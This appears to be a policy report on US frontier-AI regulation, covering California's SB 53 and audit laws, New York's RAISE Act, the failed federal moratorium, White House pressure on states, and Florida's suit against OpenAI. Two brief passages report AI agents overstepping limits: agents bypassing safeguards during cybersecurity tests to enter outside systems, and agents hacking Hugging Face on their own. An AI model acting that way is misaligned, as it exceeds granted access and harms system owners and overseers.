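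The sponsors won some points back, including the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which starts once a developer reasonably believes that an incident has happened. California allows 15 days. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also sets up an AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A large developer must file a statement with the office and help pay its costs before developing or operating a frontier model in New York. This is registration rather than licensing, since the law does not require the office to judge whether a model is safe. California's SB 53 has no similar requirement.

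The final text of New York's bill dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines by 90%. It also dropped the test based on computing costs, which would have covered companies that raise billions from investors but earn little, as well as Chinese developers with low revenue. Smaller frontier developers still have to report incidents, but only large ones can be fined for failing to do so. Bores, by then running for Congress, said the deal proved that SB 53 was a first step and not the ceiling that some in the industry had claimed.

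| Measure | Threshold | Main duties | Penalties | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly outside audit, no unreasonably risky releases | Civil suits by the attorney general | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Up to $1 million | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
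| RAISE Act, as passed | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Published safety protocol, incident reports within 72 hours, no unreasonably risky releases | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition of changes |
| RAISE Act, final | More than 10^26 operations; fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours, registration with a state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

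### California's voluntary audits

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, which returned outside evaluation to California law in voluntary form. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its AI agents had bypassed safeguards during cybersecurity tests and entered outside computer systems. MLex (2026) linked this to policymakers' growing reluctance to let AI companies evaluate themselves.

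SB 813 has a state agency set requirements for "independent verification organizations", bodies that assess the safety of AI systems. They will have to show expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with its own standards for independence and transparency. Companies could already pay for independent tests, as CIO Dive points out, and neither law requires them to, but the state will now vet the evaluators.

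Legislators also narrowed SB 813 before it reached the governor. The June 2026 version was titled *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), but the final law gives the work to an existing agency. The two laws could still make mandatory audits easier to pass later, because a legislature needs auditors it can trust before it requires audits. *Artificial intelligence* (California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization, 2025) described an early version of AB 1405 as setting minimum standards for AI audits under any state law, which would include a law requiring them.

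### What moved the governors

The best-supported explanation for why the governors signed the later bills is that they were weaker. Newsom's main written objection to SB 1047 was that it singled out models by size and cost. But SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, according to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, and its revenue test exempts even more small developers from the full duties. If that had been his deciding objection, he would probably have vetoed SB 53 too. The biggest change was in what developers had to do, and Bloomberg Law reported that Wiener had tailored the new bill to win Newsom's support. Hochul's preference for a weaker bill is clearer, because she herself proposed using SB 53's wording in New York's bill.

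Industry lobbying is probably part of the reason both governors wanted lighter duties. *New York governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* reported that she proposed her changes after tech companies lobbied, and the sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), put the companies' spending in the millions. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) praised her for bringing the act into line with California's law. But the sponsors had an interest in blaming lobbyists for what they lost, and even without lobbying, a governor whose state depends on AI companies for jobs and taxes may worry about driving them away. Hochul has also long sought a middle way between unions and business, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025). Lobbying is consistent with what happened in both states,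 but there is no direct evidence that it changed either governor's mind.

The expert report mattered in California, though less than Newsom's office implied. It gave Newsom the kind of evidence he had asked for in his veto message, and gave Wiener a basis for a bill that Newsom would find hard to refuse. But McNerney's office calls independent evaluation one of the panel's primary recommendations, and SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, left it out. A year later he signed a law with a voluntary version. New York had no equivalent, and Hochul borrowed the law that came out of California's report.

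The change of president probably helped as well, because a Democratic governor could now sign a modest safety law and present it as resistance to Trump. In 2024 Newsom could cite federal safety work under a Democratic president, but a year later his office justified SB 53 by the federal government's failure to act. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted that Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week after Trump ordered an effort to override state AI laws. She told voters that the federal government did not care about protecting them from AI.

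There is much less evidence that the governors' own electoral plans influenced their decisions. Hochul was running for re-election in 2026, and many Democrats expected Newsom to run for president in 2028, so both had reasons to avoid angering either wealthy technology donors or voters worried about AI. Those reasons favor opposite decisions, and neither governor publicly tied a decision to a campaign. Election timing does not explain the difference between the veto and the signatures either, since Newsom vetoed SB 1047 five weeks before one election and signed SB 813 eight weeks before another. California's legislature sends the governor many of its bills at the end of its session, so he decides on them in September whether or not there is an election that November.

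## The 2025 attempt to ban state AI laws

In the spring of 2025, when no state yet had a frontier AI law in force, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The House passed this moratorium by one vote in May, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1. That margin overstates the opposition, because the Senate had been almost evenly split a few hours earlier. The Republicans who decided the outcome talked mainly about states' rights, children and musicians, and much less about catastrophic risk.

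### What the ban covered

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, first proposed the moratorium in 2024, according to the Associated Press' *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, suggested it at a hearing in May 2025, and a House committee added it to Trump's tax and spending bill the same month. The moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, in the wording DLA Piper quotes.

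The final Senate draft (Congressional Record, 2025) defined an automated decision system broadly, as any process based on AI, statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. Read literally, that definition includes much of the software that banks and landlords already used to screen applicants.

States could still have passed AI laws, but would have had little reason to pass laws they couldn't enforce. Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* lists examples of what the ban would block, including Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, bans on rent-setting software, victims' right to sue over sexual deepfakes, and possibly Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects singers from imitations of their voices. None of her examples dealt with catastrophic risk. But SB 53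 and the RAISE Act were moving through state legislatures that summer, and the House ban would have made them unenforceable too.

The House proposed no federal rules to replace the state ones. Congress normally sets a national standard when it overrides state law, as it did for food labels in 1990 and trucking in 1994, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Even Google and OpenAI, which wanted preemption, had asked for something less sweeping. Google had proposed a national framework for frontier models, and OpenAI had proposed a voluntary one.

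### Why Republicans put it in a budget bill

Republicans held 53 Senate seats, seven short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. Trump's bill was moving through budget reconciliation, which can't be filibustered, so Republicans could include the moratorium and pass it without Democratic votes. Senators could try to remove the moratorium by amendment, but if that failed, Republicans could vote against it only by also voting against the president's tax cuts.

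Some House members who voted for the bill did not know it contained the moratorium. The House passed it by 215 to 214, as the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* reported. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted for it, then said two weeks later that she had been unaware of the moratorium and would have voted no. A no vote from her would have defeated the bill. She threatened to oppose the bill when it came back from the Senate if it still contained the moratorium.

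The Senate's Byrd Rule bars provisions from reconciliation bills if they do not affect the budget, or if their effect on it is merely incidental to some other purpose, according to the Center for American Progress. A plain ban on enforcing state AI laws would probably have failed that test, so Cruz made the moratorium a condition of federal money. He attached it to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for internet access, and the bill added $500 million to the program for AI infrastructure. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted this version, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025).

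Linking the moratorium to broadband funding solved the procedural problem, but opponents warned that states that regulated AI could lose their share of the whole $42 billion, not just the new $500 million. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reported that this brought more scrutiny from the parliamentarian. Cruz's committee then changed the text so that the moratorium applied only to states that took some of the new money. But a state that took it and kept enforcing its AI laws could still have lost its older broadband grants.

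This made the Senate's moratorium optional, a point mostly overlooked in the debate. Divided evenly, the new money came to about $10 million per state, so California and New York could easily have turned it down and kept their laws. Poorer and more rural states would have found that harder. Obsolete calculated that Montana and New York were due similar amounts of total BEAD funding, equal to 22% of Montana's state budget but only 0.3% of New York's. The final version would therefore have put the most pressure on rural Republican states and the least on those most likely to regulate frontier AI.

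### Supporters and opponents

The moratorium was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Obsolete named Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as its most aggressive backers in the industry. American Edge, a lobbying group that Meta funds, said it was spending at least $1 million on advertisements. In the administration, Sacks, his fellow technology adviser Michael Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick backed the moratorium.

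Supporters of the ban mainly argued that companies could not follow fifty sets of rules. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Cruz it was hard to imagine how his company would comply. Startups said compliance would be even harder for them because they had almost no money for lawyers, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI* collected similar statements from business groups. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio argued in The Financial Express' *House Republicans include a 10-year ban on US states regulating AI* that AI crosses state borders and the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Supporters also said that a pause would give Congress time to write national rules, and that a patchwork of state laws would help China.

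The argument about startups has some force against laws like Colorado's, which apply to many businesses that use AI, but much less against frontier AI laws, which mostly exempt small developers. The China argument is weaker than it sounds because, as Obsolete pointed out, China regulates AI more strictly than the United States does.

State officials from both parties opposed the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to remove it, as did 40 state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers, according to Public Citizen's *Senate Votes 99-1 To Remove AI Moratorium From Budget*. The governors supported Trump's bill and his goal of American dominance in AI, but opposed a provision that would take away their power to protect their citizens. Texas state senator Angela Paxton, a Republican, told The Texas Tribune (2025) that the moratorium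 would prevent her state from enforcing its new protections against AI child pornography.

In the Senate, the leading Republican opponents were Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who was the most vocal. Blackburn argued that the states had passed laws on online privacy and digital imitations of artists when Congress had failed to, and that Congress should not stop them until it had passed its own. Democrats agreed, and added that the House bill gave the industry a free pass. Merkley (2025) objected in *AI Civil Rights Act* to a blanket ban that came with no plan to address the risks.

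Child-safety groups and bereaved parents campaigned against the moratorium, alongside AI safety groups including Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who is suing a chatbot company over her son's death, wrote that the moratorium would let companies market dangerous products without accountability (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). ARI argued that AI would cause new problems over the next ten years and that states had to be free to respond.

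### The deal that lasted a day

On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn agreed to a compromise with Cruz. It cut the moratorium to five years and listed kinds of law that states could still enforce, including those on child online safety and those protecting a person's name, voice and likeness. She thought the deal would make Cruz more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*.

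| Version | Length | States covered | Exemptions | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House bill, May | 10 years | All | Few | The House passed it by 215 to 214 |
| Senate committee draft, late June | 10 years | Those that took the new AI money | Laws that treat AI like other technology | Cruz replaced it with the compromise |
| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 29 | 5 years | Those that took the new AI money | The same, with child safety and likeness laws named, but only without an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI | Cruz withdrew it on July 1 |

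The problem was the condition about burdens in the last row. That same night, two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI argued in *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) that the compromise probably failed to protect the laws Blackburn wanted to save. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies, and a court could well call that disproportionate. The lawyers also expected companies to be able to sue any state that tried to enforce such a law. The R Street Institute defended the deal in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, saying it simply named a few more types of exempt law. The wording favors the critics, because the condition comes after the whole list of exempt laws and seems to apply to all of it.

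Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday. Meanwhile, Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, persuaded Steve Bannon to turn his show against the deal. Nguyen reconstructs the day in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. Davis and Bannon attacked the moratorium on air as an "AI amnesty" and asked viewers to call their senators. Davis later counted 9,000 contacts from 3,000 people. Bannon also called Blackburn and promised her his audience's support if she backed out. At about 8 p.m. she announced that the language was "not acceptable", and an hour later she and Democrat Maria Cantwell filed an amendment to remove the moratorium entirely.

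Bannon and Davis said they had changed Blackburn's mind, and a lobbyist for the Future of Life Institute agreed, but her office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. In her statement that night, quoted by Axios (2025), she complained that the wording failed the people who most needed protection, which is close to what the lawyers had found. The legal analysis probably gave her the reason to leave the deal, and the calls made it easier to defy her party's leaders.

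### Why the vote was 99 to 1

If all 47 Democrats voted to remove the moratorium, they needed four Republicans. Blackburn, Hawley and Paul brought the total to 50, which was one short because an amendment fails on a tie. Susan Collins of Maine then signed on. Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025) also counted at least four Republicans on record against the moratorium by Monday night. Johnson had opposed it too, and a few others had voiced doubts, so real support for removal was probably between 51 and 55 votes. Cruz said the compromise would have passed easily if Blackburn had kept supporting it.

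Trump could still have changed the result. Cruz told the Senate that the president had called the compromise "terrific", but Trump never backed it in public. Davis had urged the White House to stay out of it, and a statement lobbyists expected at 1 a.m. never came. Thierer said many Republicans feared a primary challenge if they defied Trump, but his silence meant they weren't defying him on this issue.

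Shortly after 4 a.m., Cruz withdrew the compromise and suggested removing the moratorium by voice vote, which leaves no record of individual positions, because many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote". Blackburn asked for a recorded vote anyway, and the Senate removed the moratorium 99–1. By then, a Republican who voted to keep it would have gone on record for a measure that was going to fail, in many cases against their own governor. Cruz himself voted to remove it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the whole budget bill and had just announced his retirement, voted to keep it. According to *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, he was voting against every amendment.

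Republican leaders also had little room for a longer fight. The White House wanted the bill by July 4. The Senate passed it around noon on July 1 by 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie (Senate Daily Press Gallery, 2025). Collins, Paul and Tillis voted no, so one more Republican defection would have sunk it. The midterms were still 16 months away, and the July 4 deadline seems to have mattered more that night than the election did.

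### How much catastrophic risk mattered

The compromise is the best evidence that Blackburn cared mainly about protecting children and artists. It named child safety and artists' likenesses among the protected subjects, but nothing in it would have protected a law like the RAISE Act. She accepted it, then withdrew her support when she came to doubt those protections. In June 2026, Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that she was negotiating with the White House again, this time on a deal in which she would accept some preemption of state AI laws in exchange for online age checks, a law against digital imitations and the Kids Online Safety Act.

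The governors, and many of the conservatives who lobbied with them, argued from states' rights. That argument applies to frontier AI laws as much as to any other kind, but the people making it seldom mentioned catastrophe. Greene came closest when she wrote that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years and celebrated the vote with the words "humans are safe for now", as The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reported. The Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas nonprofit, also planned advertisements for conservative viewers that would replay old warnings about AI "going rogue" from politicians, including Cruz himself.

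AI safety groups' organizing contributed more to the moratorium's defeat than arguments about catastrophic risk did. The groups helped build the coalition, and the Institute for Law & AI produced the analysis that undermined the deal. Transformer gave them a lot of credit but called the result a victory for opponents of the technology industry rather than for AI safety. It judged that a moratorium limited to laws on extreme risks, such as SB 1047, would probably have passed.

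That bet is plausible. A narrow moratorium would have given musicians, parents' groups and most attorneys general much less to oppose, and Blackburn would probably have voted for it. Hawley and Paul might still have objected, but without Blackburn the opponents had only 50 votes. But some governors would have resisted any limit on their powers, and a narrow ban would have been harder to pass off as a budget measure. The technology consultant Evan Swarztrauber, in Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (October 2026), thought broad preemption had no political future but that preemption limited to safety testing might have one.

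### The second attempt, in the defense bill

Supporters tried again in November 2025 through the annual defense bill. Sacks and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise led the effort, which aimed to prevent regulation in New York and California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). By then California had enacted SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act was awaiting Governor Hochul's decision, so frontier AI laws were a more immediate target than in the summer.

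Trump now backed the ban publicly, but the defense bill was a harder route than reconciliation because it could be filibustered. Republicans needed Democratic votes and had little to offer in return. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) voted by a supermajority to oppose any such provision, citing facial recognition, deepfakes and teenage suicides linked to chatbots. Some Republican governors also objected, including Sanders of Arkansas, Spencer Cox of Utah and Ron DeSantis of Florida, according to Bloomberg Government's *Republican Governors Criticize Trump Push to Ban State AI Rules*.

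Supporters also never settled the argument over what the ban would cover. On December 2, with the defense bill's text due that week, the ban's exact wording was still unknown. *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA* (Adams, 2025) warned conservative readers that it might cancel state laws protecting children. *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reported that Scalise conceded the same day that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the ban, though he said Republicans were looking at other places. The Senate approved the final defense bill on December 17 without the ban. By then Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws instead.

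Trump openly supported the second attempt and it still failed, so his silence in July can't fully explain the first defeat. The two failures made it harder to win support for later proposals. Joel Thayer, who runs a technology policy group in Washington, said in October 2026 that opponents now label even narrow preemption "a gift to big tech" before anyone has seriously discussed what it would do.

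## White House pressure on states that regulate AI

After Congress refused to block state AI laws, President Trump tried to block them with an executive order, signed on December 11, 2025, that threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal broadband money. Over the next year, this pressure discouraged several Republican-led states from passing AI laws. California and New York, the main targets of the failed attempt to ban state AI laws through the defense bill, kept legislating.

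### The December 2025 order

The stated purpose of Trump's executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), is to win a race against foreign adversaries by freeing American companies from "cumbersome regulation". Trump argues that fifty sets of state rules are hard to follow, especially for startups, and that some laws, such as Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", may force AI models to give false answers. He also argues that other state laws interfere with interstate commerce by regulating conduct beyond the state's borders. The order does not mention catastrophic risk.

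It gave federal agencies several tasks:

- Lawsuits. The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- A list of targets. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, including any that may force developers to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment.
- Broadband money. States with laws on that list would lose whatever part of their BEAD grants they were not spending on building networks. This is the same program that Senator Cruz had tied to the moratorium.
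- Other grants. Agencies had to consider whether they could deny discretionary grants to states that would not agree to stop enforcing their AI laws.
- Federal standards. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.

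The parts about disclosure matter most for AI safety legislation. SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Both laws would lose most of their effect if a court ruled those requirements unconstitutional or a weaker FCC standard replaced them.

The order also told Trump's advisers to draft a law for Congress that would override state AI laws. The draft was not to override lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centers, or a state's own use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the draft, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or the Commerce Department from calling one onerous.

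A president can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law. To make airline rules uniform, Congress wrote preemption into a statute, as Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out. Without such a statute for AI, the Justice Department has to convince a court that the Constitution or an existing federal law already overrides the state's law. The order also applies its funding threat only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said in MS NOW's *Justice Department launches “task force” to attack state regulation of AI* that the president had no "free-standing authority" to punish states for laws he disliked.

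### Lawsuits and broadband money

The Justice Department created the task force on January 9, 2026, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination before it took effect on June 30. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by compelling and authorizing discrimination based on race and sex, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reported that Colorado had repealed the law by mid-July. The timing doesn't show that the federal complaint caused the repeal.

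In August the department sided with xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of people (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)). Neither case was about catastrophic risk, and an equal-protection argument would be little use against a law that requires safety plans. xAI's own arguments would be easier to reuse. It told the Colorado court that the state's law compelled speech by requiring disclosures and regulated conduct far outside Colorado's borders, and a developer could make much the same arguments against SB 53.

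The funding threat applied to about $22 billion of BEAD money that states stood to have left over after paying for network construction. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency in charge, missed its March 11 deadline to say which states could not spend their share. Its chief of staff said it was looking at only a "handful" of laws that directly affected AI development, a description that seems to fit SB 53 better than a law on chatbots.

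At a hearing in April, Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether the standard was simply that states should not make AI policy at all. Lutnick replied that everyone should work out best practices together to avoid a patchwork (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Lutnick Aiming for Non-Deployment Guidance ‘Over the Next Two Months’*). The guidance on BEAD non-deployment funds had still not appeared on September 30, when six senators from both parties asked for it (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

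NTIA said it first needed a better idea of how much an extra round of network construction would cost, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FBA, Benton Pleased By New BEAD Round, Electric Co-ops Want 'Course Correction'* (2026). That round began in November and takes nine months, according to *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations* (Neenan, 2026). States may therefore not learn whether their AI laws count as onerous until well into 2027.

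Some legislators yielded to the pressure before the list came out. In a Missouri debate, senators warned a Republican colleague, Joe Nicola, that his AI bill could cost the state $900 million (Broadband Breakfast, *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). The bill would have ensured that some person or company was always liable for harm caused by an AI model. In Louisiana, representatives pulled or stopped work on four bills after the Republican governor's office told them the White House opposed the bills.

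The threat was probably more effective because it was vague, since legislators who didn't know which laws counted as onerous had to worry about all of them. It worked best where the money mattered most. New York, whose broadband grant was tiny compared with its state budget, went ahead with the RAISE Act. By the end of September, the states that had dropped their bills had gained nothing by doing so, because NTIA still had not said how any state could spend the leftover money on anything besides building more networks.

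### The March 2026 framework

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the proposal for Congress that the order had called for. The four-page *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers much more than state laws. In it, the White House asks Congress to require age checks and protections against self-harm on AI services that children are likely to use, and to prevent data centers from raising household electricity bills. It also asks Congress to consider protecting people from digital imitations of their voice and likeness, but to let the courts decide whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work. Other parts deal with government censorship and worker training.

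The framework comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk when it recommends that Congress make sure national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand what frontier models can do, and that they plan for any security concerns, including by consulting developers. It does not address published safety plans, incident reports, outside audits or testing before release. It also recommends that Congress not create any new federal body to regulate AI.

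The framework would bar states from regulating AI development, on the grounds that it crosses state borders and affects foreign policy and national security. This would override most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. States also could not penalize a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law, even if, for example, a terrorist used it to make a biological weapon. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, which would have expired, these limits would be permanent, and the framework includes no federal duties on catastrophic risk to replace those of the states.

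The framework would let states keep their zoning powers, control over their own use of AI, and generally applicable laws, such as those against fraud. It seems to leave states less room to protect children than the December order had suggested. The order exempted "child safety protections", but the framework refers mainly to "generally applicable" laws, such as bans on child sexual abuse material, so a state law written specifically for chatbots might not qualify.

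In *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026), Axios predicted that Congress would find it "incredibly hard" to pass anything like the framework, even under Republican control. The White House had not tied the framework to a particular bill, and the framework did not settle the disputes over children and state powers that had defeated the earlier attempts.

### Utah's HB 286

The most direct clash over a frontier AI law in a Republican-led state came in Utah. In January 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who once worked at Google, introduced HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act. It would have made frontier AI companies publish safety and child-protection plans, according to Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation*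 (2026), an opinion piece in favor of the bill, adds that it would have required reports of serious safety incidents and protected whistleblowers, without creating a new agency or giving individuals a right to sue. Apart from the child-protection plans, the bill was much like SB 53, which Newsom had signed four months earlier. PPC Land put the maximum penalty at $1 million, the same as in SB 53.

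A Utah House committee unanimously approved HB 286. Then, on February 12, the White House sent the Republican leader of Utah's Senate a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the measure "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration’s AI Agenda". The memo gave no reasons and proposed no changes.

Other Republicans objected to the interference. A week later, Governor Spencer Cox said publicly that states should lead on AI policy, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). On March 3, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They cited the exemptions in his December order, although those exemptions did not apply to White House lobbying of state legislatures.

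Even so, the bill never received a final vote. The House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to "circle" it, which set it aside on the House floor (Utah Public Radio, 2026). Pressure from the White House probably stopped the bill, which had no recorded opposition in committee but stalled within days of the memo. Fiefia said he had been hearing concerns from the administration before the memo arrived.

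Utah's bills on deepfakes and companion chatbots kept advancing, according to News From The States, which suggests that the White House objected to duties on frontier developers rather than to every state AI rule. A White House official said in Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that the administration had never told a state it could not protect children. But HB 286 covered child safety as well as frontier developers. Fiefia argued for it on the House floor with the story of a teenager who, he said, had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. Concern for children had helped defeat the moratorium in the Senate in 2025, but it did not save HB 286.

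### DeSantis and the Florida House

Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida worries openly about people losing control of AI. WLRN's *DeSantis heightens push for AI rules as bill falters* (2026) reported that he said "there needs to be a way to pull the plug" at a March 2026 event with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The "AI Bill of Rights" he was promoting addressed more ordinary harms. It would have required parental consent before companion chatbots could talk to minors, made chatbots remind users that they were not human, and restricted the use of people's names and likenesses. WLRN's *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026) reported that companies that broke the rules would usually have had 45 days to fix the problem before facing $50,000 fines.

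Florida's Senate passed the bill 35–2 in March. The House assigned its version to four committees, but none held a hearing on it. DeSantis put the subject on the agenda of a special session in April. The Senate passed its own version 37–1, but House members filed no bill, so the legislation failed (CBS News' *Florida House again rejects Gov. Ron DeSantis' AI, vaccine measures*). House Speaker Daniel Perez, also a Republican, said that Trump's order had made AI a federal and national security matter.

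The order does not go quite that far, since it told Trump's advisers to leave state child-safety laws out of their proposal to Congress. Perez had other reasons to frustrate Governor DeSantis. The two men had clashed on many issues over the past year, and at the same special session the House refused to expand school vaccine exemptions, an issue unrelated to Trump's order. Still, the administration had contacted Perez to discourage the AI bill, and he cited the president's position from December to April. Perez may not have wanted to give DeSantis the bill anyway, but loyalty to Trump was at least a convenient reason to block it.

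### Florida's case against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly concealing ChatGPT's dangers from the public, a step that did not require the legislature. Prosecutors had earlier reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University. In September, a judge sent the case from federal court back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

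On September 28, five weeks before the midterm elections, Florida Attorney General Uthmeier asked a court in Highlands County to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing any new AI model without independent safeguards and third-party approval. He also asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, collecting data from children under 13 without written notice, misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety or human qualities, and letting it prolong conversations to keep users engaged, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

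Most of these requests resemble DeSantis's failed bill, but the one about new models is aimed at catastrophic risk. The motion cites OpenAI agents that had hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own, and a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about "self-improving superintelligence". Uthmeier also used the industry's calls for regulation against OpenAI, writing that executives had "asked the government to tie them to the mast" and that he was answering their "cry for help".

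OpenAI replied that it had paused training of its most capable models three days before the motion and would resume only once it had more safeguards. No ruling had been reported by early December.

If the court granted Uthmeier's request, OpenAI would need permission to develop a model, which SB 53, the RAISE Act and even SB 1047 never required. The request is therefore unlikely to succeed, especially since he was asking one county court to control work that OpenAI does largely outside Florida, based on consumer-protection claims. But suing under a consumer-protection law has an advantage, because the White House framework says that states should keep enforcing such laws against AI developers. The framework also says that states should not regulate AI development, which Uthmeier was trying to do through this suit.

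### The argument about a patchwork

The administration's main argument against state AI laws is that companies cannot follow fifty sets of rules, which supporters of the moratorium also argued in 2025. When Trump signed the December order, he said that if companies needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states, you could forget it", and that a single hostile state could stop them. By January 2026, at least 38 states had laws on subjects such as AI transparency and bias, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). The R Street Institute, where the idea of a moratorium began, called these laws "confusing, contradictory, and costly" in its *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*.

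As in 2025, this complaint is fairer when applied to broad laws like Colorado's than to frontier AI laws. California's and New York's frontier laws overlap so much that a company can satisfy most of both by following the stricter one, and neither requires state approval before a company releases a model. Utah's bill would have added a third set of broadly similar duties for a few large companies.

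The administration has a better argument when one state's decision would affect the rest of the country. Florida's Republican attorney general has sued OpenAI in Highlands County. OpenAI does not develop a separate model for Florida, so an order from that court could delay its products nationwide. This makes Florida the best example of the single hostile state that Trump warned about.

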